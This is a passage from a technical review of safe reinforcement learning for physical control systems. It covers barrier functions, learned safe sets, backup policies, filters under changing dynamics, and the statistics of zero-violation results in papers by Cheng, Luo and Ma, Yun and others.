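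The rewards of filtered DDPG started high and then fell. Cheng and colleagues attribute the good start to luck. In a few early trials, random noise slowed the car behind, so the fourth car could cruise without using fuel. In most trials the car behind did not slow down, and a cruising car had to accelerate hard at the last second to avoid being hit. This used a lot of fuel, so DDPG learned to avoid it, but it didn't find a good alternative.

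### Moving cars, unchanging rules

The environment is stationary even though the cars keep moving. Apart from noise, the third car always responds to a given speed and gap with the same acceleration. The sine wave in the lead car's rule depends on time, but it doesn't affect the filter. The filter predicts the two gaps around the fourth car one step ahead. These gaps depend on the motion of the third, fourth and fifth cars, which is determined by the current state, the chosen action and the noise. The wave does affect later rewards, but its phase advances at a constant rate, so counting the phase as part of the state makes the rules of motion the same at every step.

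The task would have been non-stationary if, for example, the drivers had started braking at 3 metres instead of 6 halfway through training. In real traffic, change also commonly comes from people adapting to the car next to them. A policy in training keeps changing how its car drives, but the other drivers in this simulation did not adapt to those changes.

The table shows what varied in the two tests and what stayed fixed.

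| Condition | Pendulum | Line of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Fixed, with the filter's mass and length 40% too high | Fixed, with drag missing from the filter's model |
| Random disturbances | None described | Gaussian noise on every car's acceleration |
| Behavior of others | No others present | Fixed driving rules that ignore the controlled car |
| Constraints | Two fixed limits on the angle | Two gaps, which vary as the neighboring cars move |
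| Sensing | Angle and speed known | Position, speed and acceleration of every car known |
| Starting states | Drawn anew for each episode | Drawn anew for each episode |
| Hardware | None | None |

Each task had two constraints, but they rarely conflicted. The pendulum's two limits are 2 radians apart, so it can't be close to both. The fourth car must stay at least 2 metres from both the third and fifth cars, which is impossible only if those two come within 4 metres of each other. The fifth car starts to brake when it is 12 metres from the third, so the fourth usually has about 8 metres of road where it can satisfy both constraints.

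### Strong motors and a repeat with a weak one

The controller could apply a lot of force in both tests. The pendulum's motor was 7.5 times as strong as the simulator's default. For the cars, the only limit on acceleration in the paper is 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. A car braking at that rate from 30 metres per second stops within 4.5 metres, while one braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres.

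Strong actuators make it harder to notice the flaw in a barrier function that ignores speed, because a machine that can stop almost at once can usually approach a limit fast without crossing it. The paper describes its constraints only as limits on the angle and the gaps and does not give the barrier functions, so it is unclear how much they accounted for speed. Either way, the absence of safety violations in the car test is weak evidence about cars with ordinary brakes.

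*A Brief Look into How Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Compare* (Hamilton, 2020), a university course project, repeated the pendulum test on a small scale with a much weaker motor, using a modified version of Cheng and colleagues' DDPG code. Hamilton narrowed the safe range to 15 degrees on either side and reports a torque limit of 2. He trained each version with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, one of them taken from the original work. He then ran each trained policy 100 times, always starting it inside the safe range and almost at rest. The table shows the share of runs that stayed safe.

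| Training and test | Seed 8 | Seed 1964 | Seed 1754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, training starts anywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No filter, training starts in the safe range | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter in training and in the test | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter in training only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

One of the three filtered controllers failed every time, though unfiltered policies never failed from the same starting states. The motor was strong enough to counter gravity at 15 degrees, where gravity accelerates the pendulum outward by 3.9 radians per second squared and the motor can accelerate it back by up to 6.

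A barrier on the angle alone could explain the failure. Halfway to the limit, with a decay rate of 0.5, such a barrier allows an outward speed of about 1.3 radians per second, but a motor with a torque of 2 can stop the pendulum before the limit only if its speed is below about 0.9. The filter would then let the pendulum reach a state from which the motor can't stop it in time. This explanation is a guess, and an error in the modified code could have had the same effect. The project doesn't contradict the original result, which concerned a wider safe range and a stronger motor, but it suggests that the result depends on those conditions.

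The last row of the table agrees with the quadcopter tests of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, in which policies trained with a filter also came to rely on it. Hamilton also tried to determine whether three policies were safe using a formal verification tool. The tool gave exactly the same answer for all three, which he took as a possible sign of a flaw in his setup.

### How much faster the filtered policies learned

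Cheng and colleagues claim that their method speeds up learning as well as improving safety, and they attribute the speedup to the smaller range of policies left to explore. They show the speedup in reward curves but give no percentage in the text, so a figure such as "30 to 60 percent fewer samples" would have to come from someone's reading of the curves or from other experiments.

Hamilton's project suggests that the filtered version may learn faster because of where it starts. As he describes the algorithm, the filtered version redraws any unsafe starting state until it gets a safe one, whereas his ordinary DDPG runs started at any angle. When he restricted ordinary DDPG to safe starting states, it learned about as fast as the filtered version. The filtered version's reward also kept fluctuating, while ordinary DDPG's settled about halfway through training.

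If Cheng and colleagues' unfiltered runs also started anywhere on the circle, about 68 percent of those episodes would have begun outside the safe region, before the policy had acted. A pendulum that starts hanging straight down also loses almost 10 points of reward in the first step, while one at rest inside the safe region loses at most 1. Part of the gap in both violations and reward would then come from the starting states, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to work out how much. The car test is less open to this doubt, because the paper reports collisions in almost all unfiltered trials but not every one, and a policy could hardly have avoided a collision if the cars had started in contact.

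A faster learning curve could also be due to chance. The doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021), shows six DDPG runs on another balancing task. The runs differed only in their random seed, yet one didn't improve at all. Because otherwise identical runs can differ this much, a comparison needs many seeds to show that the method caused a faster curve.

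### The numbers the paper leaves out

The text of the paper does not state the number of runs, seeds or episodes, the length of an episode, the size of the noise, the distribution of starting states or the decay rate. Cheng's thesis reports both experiments again without adding these details. There must have been more than one run, since the paper mentions that unfiltered TRPO did well in "some experiments", but it does not give the proportion.

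The size of the noise matters as much as the number of runs. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, a violation will eventually happen, but it could take a hundred steps or a billion, depending on how large the noise is relative to the filter's margin. Without the noise size and the number of runs, readers can't tell from the paper whether the filter passed a demanding test or an easy one.

The code is public. According to rcheng805's *RL-CBF*, each task's scripts contain the adjustable settings, and a finished run saves the reward and trajectory of every episode. The paper's saved data are in a separate download because of their size. Readers could use those files to count episodes and violations, but not any runs the researchers didn't keep.

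The later version in OmniSafe can't fill the gaps either, because it differs from the original in ways that affect safety. Its band extends only 1.5 standard deviations on each side, which covers about 87 percent of a normal distribution. Its Gaussian process also learns the error of a model with a mass and length of 2, but the filter adds this correction to the wrong model, one in which both are 1. If the pendulum's true mass and length are 1, that model needs no correction, and the filter overestimates the effect of gravity by about 50 percent. This happens to make the filter more cautious when the pendulum falls outward, so a good safety record for this version would prove little about the original.

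### What zero violations can support

Suppose that a violation has the same probability $p$ in every trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with such a record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

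The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about $-3$, and statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Ten trials without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26 percent, a hundred with up to 3 percent, and a thousand with up to 0.3 percent. Showing that violations happen in fewer than one trial in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without any.

For the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, $n$ is unknown, and it isn't obvious what should count as a trial. Counting steps would give a large number, but consecutive steps are nearly identical, so they are far from independent. Episodes are better, though all episodes in one training run share the same initial network weights and a model built from the same history. This dependence can be strong: in Hamilton's table, for each trained controller, either all 100 test runs were safe or none were. His 300 runs with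 the filter therefore contain hardly more information about the training method than three runs would, one per controller. One failure among three seeds is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

The policy also changes during training, so the violation probability may differ from episode to episode. In that case, $n$ episodes without a violation limit only the *average* probability to about $3/n$. The risk could be concentrated at the beginning, when the policy is random and the Gaussian process has seen no data. A single training run without violations is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a violation probability of up to 95 percent in its first episode. Because the filter is meant to ensure safety from the first action, the number of times the researchers started training from scratch matters most here. With five such runs, all without violations,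 the upper limit for the first episode is still 45 percent.

The car test can't show that the remaining risk with the filter is small, but it takes much less data to show that the filter helps. If five of ten training runs had collisions and the filter made no difference, those five would be exactly the five runs without the filter in only 1 of 252 possible arrangements. The contrast in the car test was about this stark, so it is reasonable to believe that the filter prevented most of the collisions there.

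All of these calculations also assume that future trials will resemble past ones. The noise in the car test was Gaussian, as the filter's error band assumes, but real drivers fit that assumption less well. In a thesis, Cheng compared several common models of uncertainty with recorded highway driving and concluded that they can be far off in predicting rare events, which are the ones that cause crashes.

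The thesis also reports a test with a stated number of trials, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal among 3 to 12 other moving agents, about half of which made no attempt to avoid it. Cheng developed a new filter for this setting, with a curved barrier and a model of how errors in different parts of the state are related. With this filter, 1.5 percent of 1,000 randomized trials ended in a collision, compared with 15 percent for a filter that ignored uncertainty. That puts the new filter's true collision rate in this simulation between roughly 0.8 and 2.5 percent. In only 20 trials, a filter with a collision rate of 1.5 percent would have a 74 percent chance of no collisions.

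## Methods that learn the barrier or the safe region

The filters described so far need a valid barrier function before they can correct anything. Cheng and colleagues call it a significant assumption that someone supplies a valid safe set. The formula fits on one line for a car with known brakes, but there is usually no formula to write down for a quadcopter flying a loop close to a ceiling. Researchers have therefore tried to find the safe set with a program, or to work without an explicit description of it.

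### States that are safe only for the moment

A designer can usually list the states that count as accidents. It is harder to find the states in which an accident has not happened yet but is already unavoidable. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call these states *irrecoverable*, and the car 5 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second was in such a state.

Irrecoverable states can make up much of the region that the designer calls safe. Suppose the simulated pendulum has its default torque limit of 2, and the designer forbids only angles more than 1.5 radians from upright. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to 0.41 radians. From rest at 0.5 radians, the pendulum falls past 1.5 radians in about 0.9 seconds, even with the motor pushing back at full torque. At 1 radian, the motor can keep it within 1.5 radians only if it is already swinging back toward the top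 at about 2.1 radians per second or more.

### Value functions as barriers

If crashes do no harm, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the irrecoverable states. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the program a reward of 1 for every safe step and end the episode at the first violation. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total discounted reward obtainable from state $s$. If some policy can stay safe forever from there, then

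$$V^*(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. If every policy fails within 10 steps, $V^*(s)$ is at most about 9.6. A threshold $R$ between the two values separates the states, and Tan and colleagues prove that $h=V^*-R$ is then a control barrier function. The gap is so wide that a learned estimate of $V^*$ may be wrong by up to about 45 at every state and still give a valid barrier for some threshold.

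The theorem assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. The weak pendulum breaks this assumption. If it starts at rest just beyond 0.41 radians, the time it takes to fall grows without limit as the starting angle approaches 0.41. With the threshold of 50 that Tan and colleagues use, even a perfect value function would classify a state as safe if the fall took 69 steps or more.

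The error bound must also hold at every state, which is hard to check for a neural network. In a test on a cart that balances a pole, an ordinary network's policy scored 493 out of 500 on average over five runs, but the barrier conditions held at 48 percent of the sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the range that $V^*$ can take raised that share to 75 percent, but the share of states classified as safe fell from 77 to 48 percent. When the network was also trained directly on known unsafe states, the barrier conditions held at still more states. A network can evidently produce a good policy and a poor barrier, because the policy visits only a small part of the state space.

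### CRABS

Luo and Ma search for the states at which a learned barrier fails. Their algorithm, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), begins without equations of motion. It needs a list of unsafe states and an initial policy that is safe, though it may be useless for the task. It then trains a neural network to represent a function $h$ with three properties:

- $h$ is at least 0 at the starting state.
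- $h$ is negative at every unsafe state.
- If $h(s)\ge0$ and the machine follows its current policy, $h$ is also at least 0 at every next state that the learned model considers possible.

If the model's predictions include the true next state, it follows by induction that the machine never reaches an unsafe state. The last property is the barrier condition with a decay rate of 1 for one fixed policy, so $h$, like the certificates of Prajna and Jadbabaie, has to be renewed whenever the policy changes.

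The formula for $h$ takes care of the first two properties:

$$h(s)=1-\ln\!\left(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\right)-B(s).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a handcrafted function that is near 0 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the starting state the logarithm is $\ln 2$, so $h$ is about 0.31 whatever the network has learned. At an unsafe state $h$ is negative, because $B$ is above 1 and the logarithm is always positive. The formula for $B$ in the paper's appendix doesn't quite fit this description. It gives 0 at the limit and reaches 1 only 1 percent beyond it, so $h$ could still be positive in a thin strip of unsafe states, from 1.5 to 1.515 radians for the pendulum.

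The network has to learn the third property, so the program searches for states where it fails. The program keeps 10,000 candidate states inside the region where $h\ge0$ and moves them toward states whose predicted next state has the lowest $h$. It adds random noise to these moves so that the candidates don't all end up in the same place. It then adjusts $h$ to remove the failures it has found, and repeats the search. Luo and Ma call this *adversarial training*.

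One round of CRABS has four steps:

1. Collect data. At each time step, the program draws 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and carries out one that keeps every predicted next state inside the certified region. If there is none, the certified policy acts as a *safeguard policy* and chooses the action itself.
2. Train five neural networks on the data to predict the next state. Their five predictions together serve as the set of possible next states.
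3. Train a new certificate, with a penalty wherever its $h$ is lower than that of the previous certificate.
4. Improve the policy for the task, and correct it at states where it would leave the certified region.

The penalty in step 3 favors a larger region. Additional data also helps the region grow, because the five networks then disagree less, which makes the third property easier to satisfy. In one of the cart tasks, Luo and Ma show the region spreading from near the initial policy toward places with higher reward.

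A search can overlook a failure, and the five networks can share an error. Luo and Ma say in a footnote that, for these reasons, they do not aim for "end-to-end formal guarantees of safety". The evidence for CRABS is therefore experimental.

### Four tasks near the safety limit

The tests use a pendulum, which has two state variables, and a cart with a pole, which has four. In three of the four tasks, the best policy has to operate close to a safety limit.

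| Task | Machine | Safety limits | Behavior with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Pendulum | Angle within 1.5 radians | Staying upright |
| Tilt | Pendulum | Angle within 1.5 radians | Leaning at 0.41 radians, the most the motor can hold |
| Move | Cart and pole | Angle within 0.2 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Moving the cart far from the centre |
| Swing | Cart and pole | Angle within 1.5 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Tilting the pole as far as possible |

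CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task and reached reasonable rewards. All four comparison methods had many violations, with at least 80 unsafe trajectories each even on the pendulum. One of them, the widely used off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), earned more reward than CRABS on the two cart tasks. Two others first trained on 40,000 recorded steps that included accidents, and their violation counts exclude those accidents.

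The violation count for CRABS also leaves out the training of its initial safe policy. Luo and Ma took that policy from an ordinary SAC run of up to 100,000 steps, choosing the first intermediate policy that tested as safe. That run had no certificate and probably included violations. On a real machine, the initial policy would have to come from somewhere else, such as an engineer. Four runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53 percent per run, by the calculation used for the original pendulum test. Still, the contrast with the other methods is convincing evidence that the certificate prevents most accidents.

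Luo and Ma also replaced the learned certificate with a handcrafted one and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This variant earned little reward and had many violations. They suspect that the safeguard policy sometimes found no action that stayed inside the handcrafted region, which happens when the region contains irrecoverable states. A control engineer might have designed a better certificate, so the result doesn't show that learned barriers are better than handcrafted ones in general.

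Learning the certificate is slow even for systems this small. A run took about 12 hours on three of the tasks and 60 hours on Swing, 33 of them spent learning the certificate. Luo and Ma expect the dynamics model to be the main obstacle in larger systems, since it would need far more data.

### Sum-of-squares synthesis

When a system's equations of motion are polynomials, *sum-of-squares synthesis* can find a barrier and prove that it is valid at every state. A computer chooses the coefficients of a polynomial barrier, and each barrier condition becomes a requirement that some polynomial is never negative. This is hard to check directly, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, $x^2-2x+3$ equals $(x-1)^2+2$. Convex optimization can search for such a decomposition, and finding one proves the condition for all states. The optimization usually alternates between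 the barrier and the controller, because searching for both together isn't convex.

The method can miss valid barriers because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The computation also grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree 6, the computer has to find a matrix with 10 rows for two state variables and 286 rows for ten. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid explicit barrier functions because of this kind of poor scaling.

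### Backup policies that learn

The backup policies described earlier define the safe set by simulation. Suppose the designer knows a small *base set* in which a simple controller can keep the machine forever, for instance close to a balanced position. Let $\Phi(s,\tau)$ be the state that the backup policy would reach $\tau$ seconds after starting from $s$. The barrier is

$$h_T(s)=\min\left\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T}h\big(\Phi(s,\tau)\big),\ h_B\big(\Phi(s,T)\big)\right\},$$

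where $h$ measures the distance to the designer's limits and $h_B$ is at least 0 inside the base set. A state with $h_T(s)\ge0$ can't be irrecoverable, provided that the simulation is correct.

Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network as a backup policy alongside the designed ones to enlarge the safe set. A state counts as safe if at least one backup policy can bring the machine to safety from there. An untrained network can do this from few states, so it adds little to the set, but it can't make the set smaller or less safe. The set grows as the network improves.

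The network learns from the trajectories that the filter must already simulate for every backup policy at each step. Its reward for a trajectory is a smoothed version of $h_T$, so it learns to keep away from the limits and to arrive well inside the base set. A backup policy that fails in simulation does not affect the machine. Rabiee and Safari also reduced the number of equations needed to calculate how the outcome depends on the current state, from the usual $n+n^2$ to $2n$ for $n$ state variables.

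The safe set is provably forward invariant throughout training if the equations of motion are exact and the designed controllers can keep the base sets invariant. The proof also requires a margin to cover the times between simulated points, since the filter checks the predicted trajectory only at those points.

The test used a pendulum with a motor strong enough to hold it still at any angle. The two designed backup policies returned it to base sets around 0 and 1.57 radians, and the task was to hold it at 0.8. Neither designed policy could reach its base set from there in time, so the filter kept the pendulum away from the target, although the target was safe. After 100 episodes of training, the network's part of the safe set included the target, and the rewards rose above those of the version without the network. Ordinary SAC had several violations. The filter had none with or without the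 trained backup policy, so in this test the training improved performance rather than safety.

### A backup policy for a ten-dimensional quadcopter

Yun and colleagues apply the idea to a larger system. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy and then the task policy.

In the first phase, the program learns to reach the base set quickly without breaking a limit. It receives a reward of $\beta^N$ for arriving safely after $N$ steps and nothing for a violation. With $\beta=0.99$, the reward is 0.82 for arriving after 20 steps and 0.67 after 40. Any crashes in this phase happen only in the simulator. The designer has to certify only the base set and its linear controller, not the trained policy, because the simulation checks for each state whether the rescue works.

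In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed. A QP corrects each action so that the margins along the simulated backup trajectory don't shrink too fast. Its constraints are linear in the action, and the backup policy's action always satisfies them inside the safe set. The task policy learns from gradients passed through the QP, as in the method of Emam and colleagues.

Yun and colleagues prove that the corrected policy is safe from every starting state in the safe set, however badly the task policy is trained. The proof requires exact, deterministic equations of motion in which the action enters linearly. For safety between control steps, the controller must also be sufficiently fast, and the simulated rescue must be checked at closely spaced times.

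Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines and deliberately chose target paths that leave the safe set. A vehicle with three state variables had to follow a wave reaching 2.5 metres to either side of the centre of a lane, while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A quadcopter with ten state variables and four controls had to fly a vertical loop reaching a height of 3.5 metres, while staying under a ceiling at 3 metres. They trained each method with 10 seeds and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes. The errors below measure the distance from the target path.

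| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: error (m) | Quadcopter: safe episodes | Quadcopter: error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| CBF-RL, filter kept | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL, designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
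| PS2-RL, trained backup policy | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

PS2-RL had no violations in 10,000 episodes on either the vehicle or the quadcopter. SAC with a high penalty also had none on the vehicle, though no theorem guarantees its safety, so a reader couldn't have distinguished the two methods from those test results alone. On the quadcopter, SAC with a high penalty broke the limit in about 0.1 percent of episodes, by at most 4 millimetres.

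Model predictive shielding also relies on a backup policy. Yun and colleagues classify it as provably safe, but in their vehicle test, where the controller acts only at fixed intervals, the vehicle left the lane in about 220 of 10,000 episodes.

The vehicle's CBF-RL filter used a sum-of-squares barrier, which was safe but extremely cautious. With this filter, the vehicle's error was 1.75 metres, about what it would get by driving straight down the middle of the lane and ignoring the wave. Even a perfect driver would have an error of about 0.35 metres, because part of the wave lies outside the lane. The quadcopter's CBF-RL filter used a higher-order barrier that could correct the thrust but not the rotation, which may explain much of its large error.

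The trained backup policy explains the difference between the last two rows. It could rescue the quadcopter from 84 percent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 percent for the designed policy. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69 and 36 percent. In a separate study of the vehicle with a longer horizon, Yun and colleagues compared the safe set with a numerical approximation of the largest possible safe set. At 5 metres per second, the trained policy's set covered 98 percent of that approximation.

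They also removed the QP from the trained quadcopter policies, and no episode stayed safe. Adding the QP only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41 to 45 percent worse. Adding two walls, one metre to either side, raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312. The quadcopter still had no violations after retraining with a new base set, and the time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

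### Implicit safe sets

Zhao, He and Liu assume less knowledge of the machine in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*. "Model-free" here means that the designer has no equations for the machine, but the algorithm can use a simulator to find the state a given action would lead to.

The barrier comes from a rule for robots that avoid round obstacles on a flat surface. Written so that safe states have $h\ge0$, its simplest version for a head-on approach is

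$$h=d-d_{\min}-\sigma-kv,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest allowed distance, $\sigma$ is a small extra margin and $v$ is the closing speed. If the robot can brake at $b$, the rule requires $k\ge v_{\max}/b$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible closing speed. Under full braking the margin then changes at the rate $-v+kb$, which is never negative, so a safe action always exists. The price is extra distance: at top speed the term $kv$ is at least twice the braking distance. A larger $k$ leaves more safe actions to choose from but makes the robot more cautious, and in the tests it lowered the reward.

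Without equations there are no linear constraints, so the algorithm can't use a QP. It starts from the proposed action and tries changes in several random directions, doubling the size of each change until the simulator reports a safe result. It then locates the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by bisection and picks the safe action closest to the proposal. If no direction leads to a safe action, it searches a grid. Ten directions gave 36 percent more reward than three but took over three times as long. The simulator accounted for 98 percent of the computation.

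Zhao and colleagues proved forward invariance under conditions they describe as easy to meet. The robot must be able to produce every combination of acceleration and turning within its limits, and at most one obstacle may be critical at a time. The first version of the proof also assumed that time steps were almost zero. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) extended it to longer steps, during which acceleration and turning rate stay constant. They also added a routine that stops the robot from circling an obstacle forever, and proved that a robot starting outside the certified set returns to it in finite time.

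The original tests used Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. In eight environments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding fixed pillars or circular danger zones on the ground. With five seeds per environment, the filtered robot had no violations and earned about 95 percent as much reward as the comparison methods, which continued to have violations even with a cost limit of zero. The filter's predictions came from the same simulator that the robot moved in, so they were exact, which they would not be on a real robot.

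The algorithm also worked without violations on a four-legged robot with 12 controls and one danger zone. The barrier is no more complicated for this robot than for a wheeled one, because it depends only on distances and speeds, not on the joints. But the method relies on an assumption about acceleration and turning that is plausible for wheels and doubtful for legs, since a leg in mid-air can't push.

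### Knowledge, proof and size

The methods differ mainly in what the designer has to know before training starts.

| Method | Needed in advance | Proved | Only observed | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value functions, Tan and colleagues | Unsafe states, and a place where crashes are harmless | Valid barrier if the value estimate is accurate enough everywhere | How often the learned barrier is valid | Cart and pole, 4 state variables |
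| CRABS, Luo and Ma | Unsafe states and a safe initial policy | Nothing for the complete algorithm | No violations in four runs per task | Cart and pole, 4 state variables |
| Sum-of-squares barrier, as used by Yun and colleagues | Polynomial equations of motion | Barrier condition at every state | Very cautious driving | Vehicle, 3 state variables |
| Trained backup policy, Rabiee and Safari | Exact equations, base sets and their controllers | Safety throughout training | Growth of the safe set | Pendulum, 2 state variables |
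| PS2-RL, Yun and colleagues | Exact equations, one base set and its controller | Safety with any task policy | Better tracking | Quadcopter, 10 state variables |
| Implicit safe set, Zhao and colleagues | Simulator, limits on speed, braking and turning | Safety with one critical obstacle at a time | Rewards close to those of other methods | Four-legged robot, 12 controls |

Of these methods, only CRABS learns the dynamics while trying to avoid accidents, and it has no proof of safety. The methods that prove safety during training rely on exact predictions of the machine's motion from equations or a simulator. Yun and colleagues defend this reliance by arguing that a formal guarantee is generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

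Adding an error band, as Cheng and colleagues do, would be harder for a backup policy than for an ordinary barrier. Their filter predicts one step, while a backup policy has to be simulated over its whole horizon, and errors can grow with each step. Near the angle where full motor torque just balances the weak pendulum, an error of 0.001 radians grows to about 0.02 within a second. A band wide enough to cover that growth would shrink the safe set that the training was meant to enlarge.

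## When the dynamics change over time

Cheng and colleagues write the residual as $d(s)$, a function of the state and not of time, so a measurement from an hour ago counts as evidence about what will happen at the same state now. Their safety proof relies on this at every step, because they compute an error band from past motion and assume the next motion will fall inside it. If a tyre loses air or a battery runs down, the band still describes the machine as it was before the change.

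The uncertainty band of a Gaussian process (GP) also does not show that the dynamics have changed, because with fixed kernel settings, surprising measurements shift the band without widening it.

### A jump in a one-dimensional system

Suppose a system moves according to $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t+d$ and is safe as long as $s\le1$, so $h=1-s$. The decay rate is $\eta=0.5$. The GP has learned $d=0$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the filter uses $k=2$. At $s=0.95$ the margin is 0.05, of which at least 0.025 must remain after the step. The filter reserves another 0.02 for the error in $d$, so it allows actions up to

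$$a = 0.05-0.025-0.02 = 0.005.$$

Now $d$ jumps to 0.1. If the policy takes the largest action the filter allows, the next state is $0.95+0.005+0.1=1.055$, outside the safe set. The error is ten standard deviations. Even $k=4.7$, which the union bound gave for 20,000 steps, would have let the system reach 1.028.

The system then stays outside the limit. If the estimate stays the same and the policy keeps pushing outward, the next states are 1.108 and 1.134, and the state approaches 1.16. At each step the filter picks an action that should bring the system back toward the limit, but the unexpected push of 0.1 more than cancels this correction.

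How long this lasts depends on how quickly the estimate changes. Cheng and colleagues train their GP on about the latest 1,000 points. If all of these lie near the same state, the estimate is roughly their mean, which is $0.1\,n/1000$ after $n$ steps under the new dynamics. The band reaches the true value when the mean reaches 0.08, after 800 steps. A GP that never discarded its 1,000 old points would need 4,000 steps. Their algorithm updates the GP only between episodes, so with episodes of 200 steps the filter would run with a wrong band for four episodes. The correction is faster at states with few old measurements, because the new ones soon outnumber them.

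Re-estimating the noise level from the data hardly helps. When half of the 1,000 points are at 0 and half at 0.1, their standard deviation is 0.05, but the standard error of their mean is only about 0.0016. The GP would fit the difference between the two groups as noise and return a narrow band around 0.05.

Even a perfect new estimate of the dynamics may not be enough. In the earlier wet-road example, a filter could have an exact estimate of how much braking had weakened. But if its barrier function still used the old braking distance, it would classify some states as safe even though the car could no longer stop in time. The safe set has to shrink as braking weakens, and the car may already be outside the new set.

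### Forgetting old data and detecting changes

A shorter memory speeds up the correction. A mean over the last 20 points needs only 16 steps to bring the new value into the band. However, its random error is about seven times as large as that of a mean over 1,000 points, and the filter, like a disturbance observer, loses information about states visited earlier. At states far from those 20 points, the band is as wide as before training. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter in the example would reserve a margin of 0.2 and push the system away from the limit with an action of $-0.175$ or lower.

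Other versions give old data less and less weight, or discard all of it at regular intervals. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, list these techniques and point out that they were developed for problems without safety constraints.

A change detector keeps all the data until new measurements are inconsistent with the model. If measurements are nearly exact, the first one after the jump is ten standard deviations from the model's prediction, and the detector can detect the change immediately. But that measurement comes from the same step that took the system to 1.055, so the detector can shorten the violation but not prevent it.

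The alarm threshold is also a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. If errors are normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations causes a false alarm about every 20 steps, and four standard deviations about every 16,000. But a high threshold can miss slow changes. If $d$ rises by 0.0001 per step, no single measurement stands out from the ones just before it, but the mean of the last 1,000 points lags the current value by 0.05, well over the 0.02 that the filter holds in reserve. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method that restarts from a backup policy after an alarm, because the alarm may not go off reliably.

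In *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) use a different trigger. Their controller switches from performing its task to improving its model when the GP's uncertainty is too high. This collects data efficiently and keeps the barrier condition feasible with high probability. But it would fail to detect a change in the dynamics wherever the GP already has plenty of data, for the reason given above.

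### Limiting the change in advance

Li and colleagues avoid the need for detection by assuming a limit on how fast things can change. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, extends the SafeOpt method for tuning settings safely. It includes time in the kernel, so that measurements lose relevance as they age and the band widens again. It also uses a bound $L(t)$ on how much any safety value can change in one time step. If $l$ is the lowest plausible value at a setting that was safe before, a setting at distance $r$ counts as safe only if

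$$l - L_x r - L(t)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $L_x$ limits how steeply the value changes between settings. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting that the algorithm considers safe really is safe at all times, provided that these bounds and the usual bound on the function's norm are correct. In tests on synthetic data and a simulation of gas compressors, TVSafeOpt compared favorably with SafeOpt.

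The set of safe settings can shrink under this rule, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. Stopping may be acceptable when tuning a compressor, but a quadcopter in flight must keep choosing actions.

A rate limit suits gradual wear better than sudden failure. If $d$ in the example can change by at most 0.001 per step, the filter has to add only 0.001 to its reserve for each step since the last measurement. To be ready for a jump of 0.1, it has to hold an extra 0.1 at all times, which amounts to a fixed worst-case margin. Even a policy that always pushes outward could then bring the system no closer than 0.24 to the limit, compared with 0.04 under the original band. The fixed margin is the only one of these responses that would have prevented the violation, and it works only if the designer foresaw a jump of that size.

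Gradual change also makes forecasting possible. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) forecast a new policy's performance and test the forecast statistically before adopting the policy. Their method requires the problem to vary smoothly. They also use "safe" in a different sense. Tomashevskiy (2026) notes in the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* that a policy is safe in this sense if it improves performance, whether or not it breaks other constraints.

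### Margins that grow after errors

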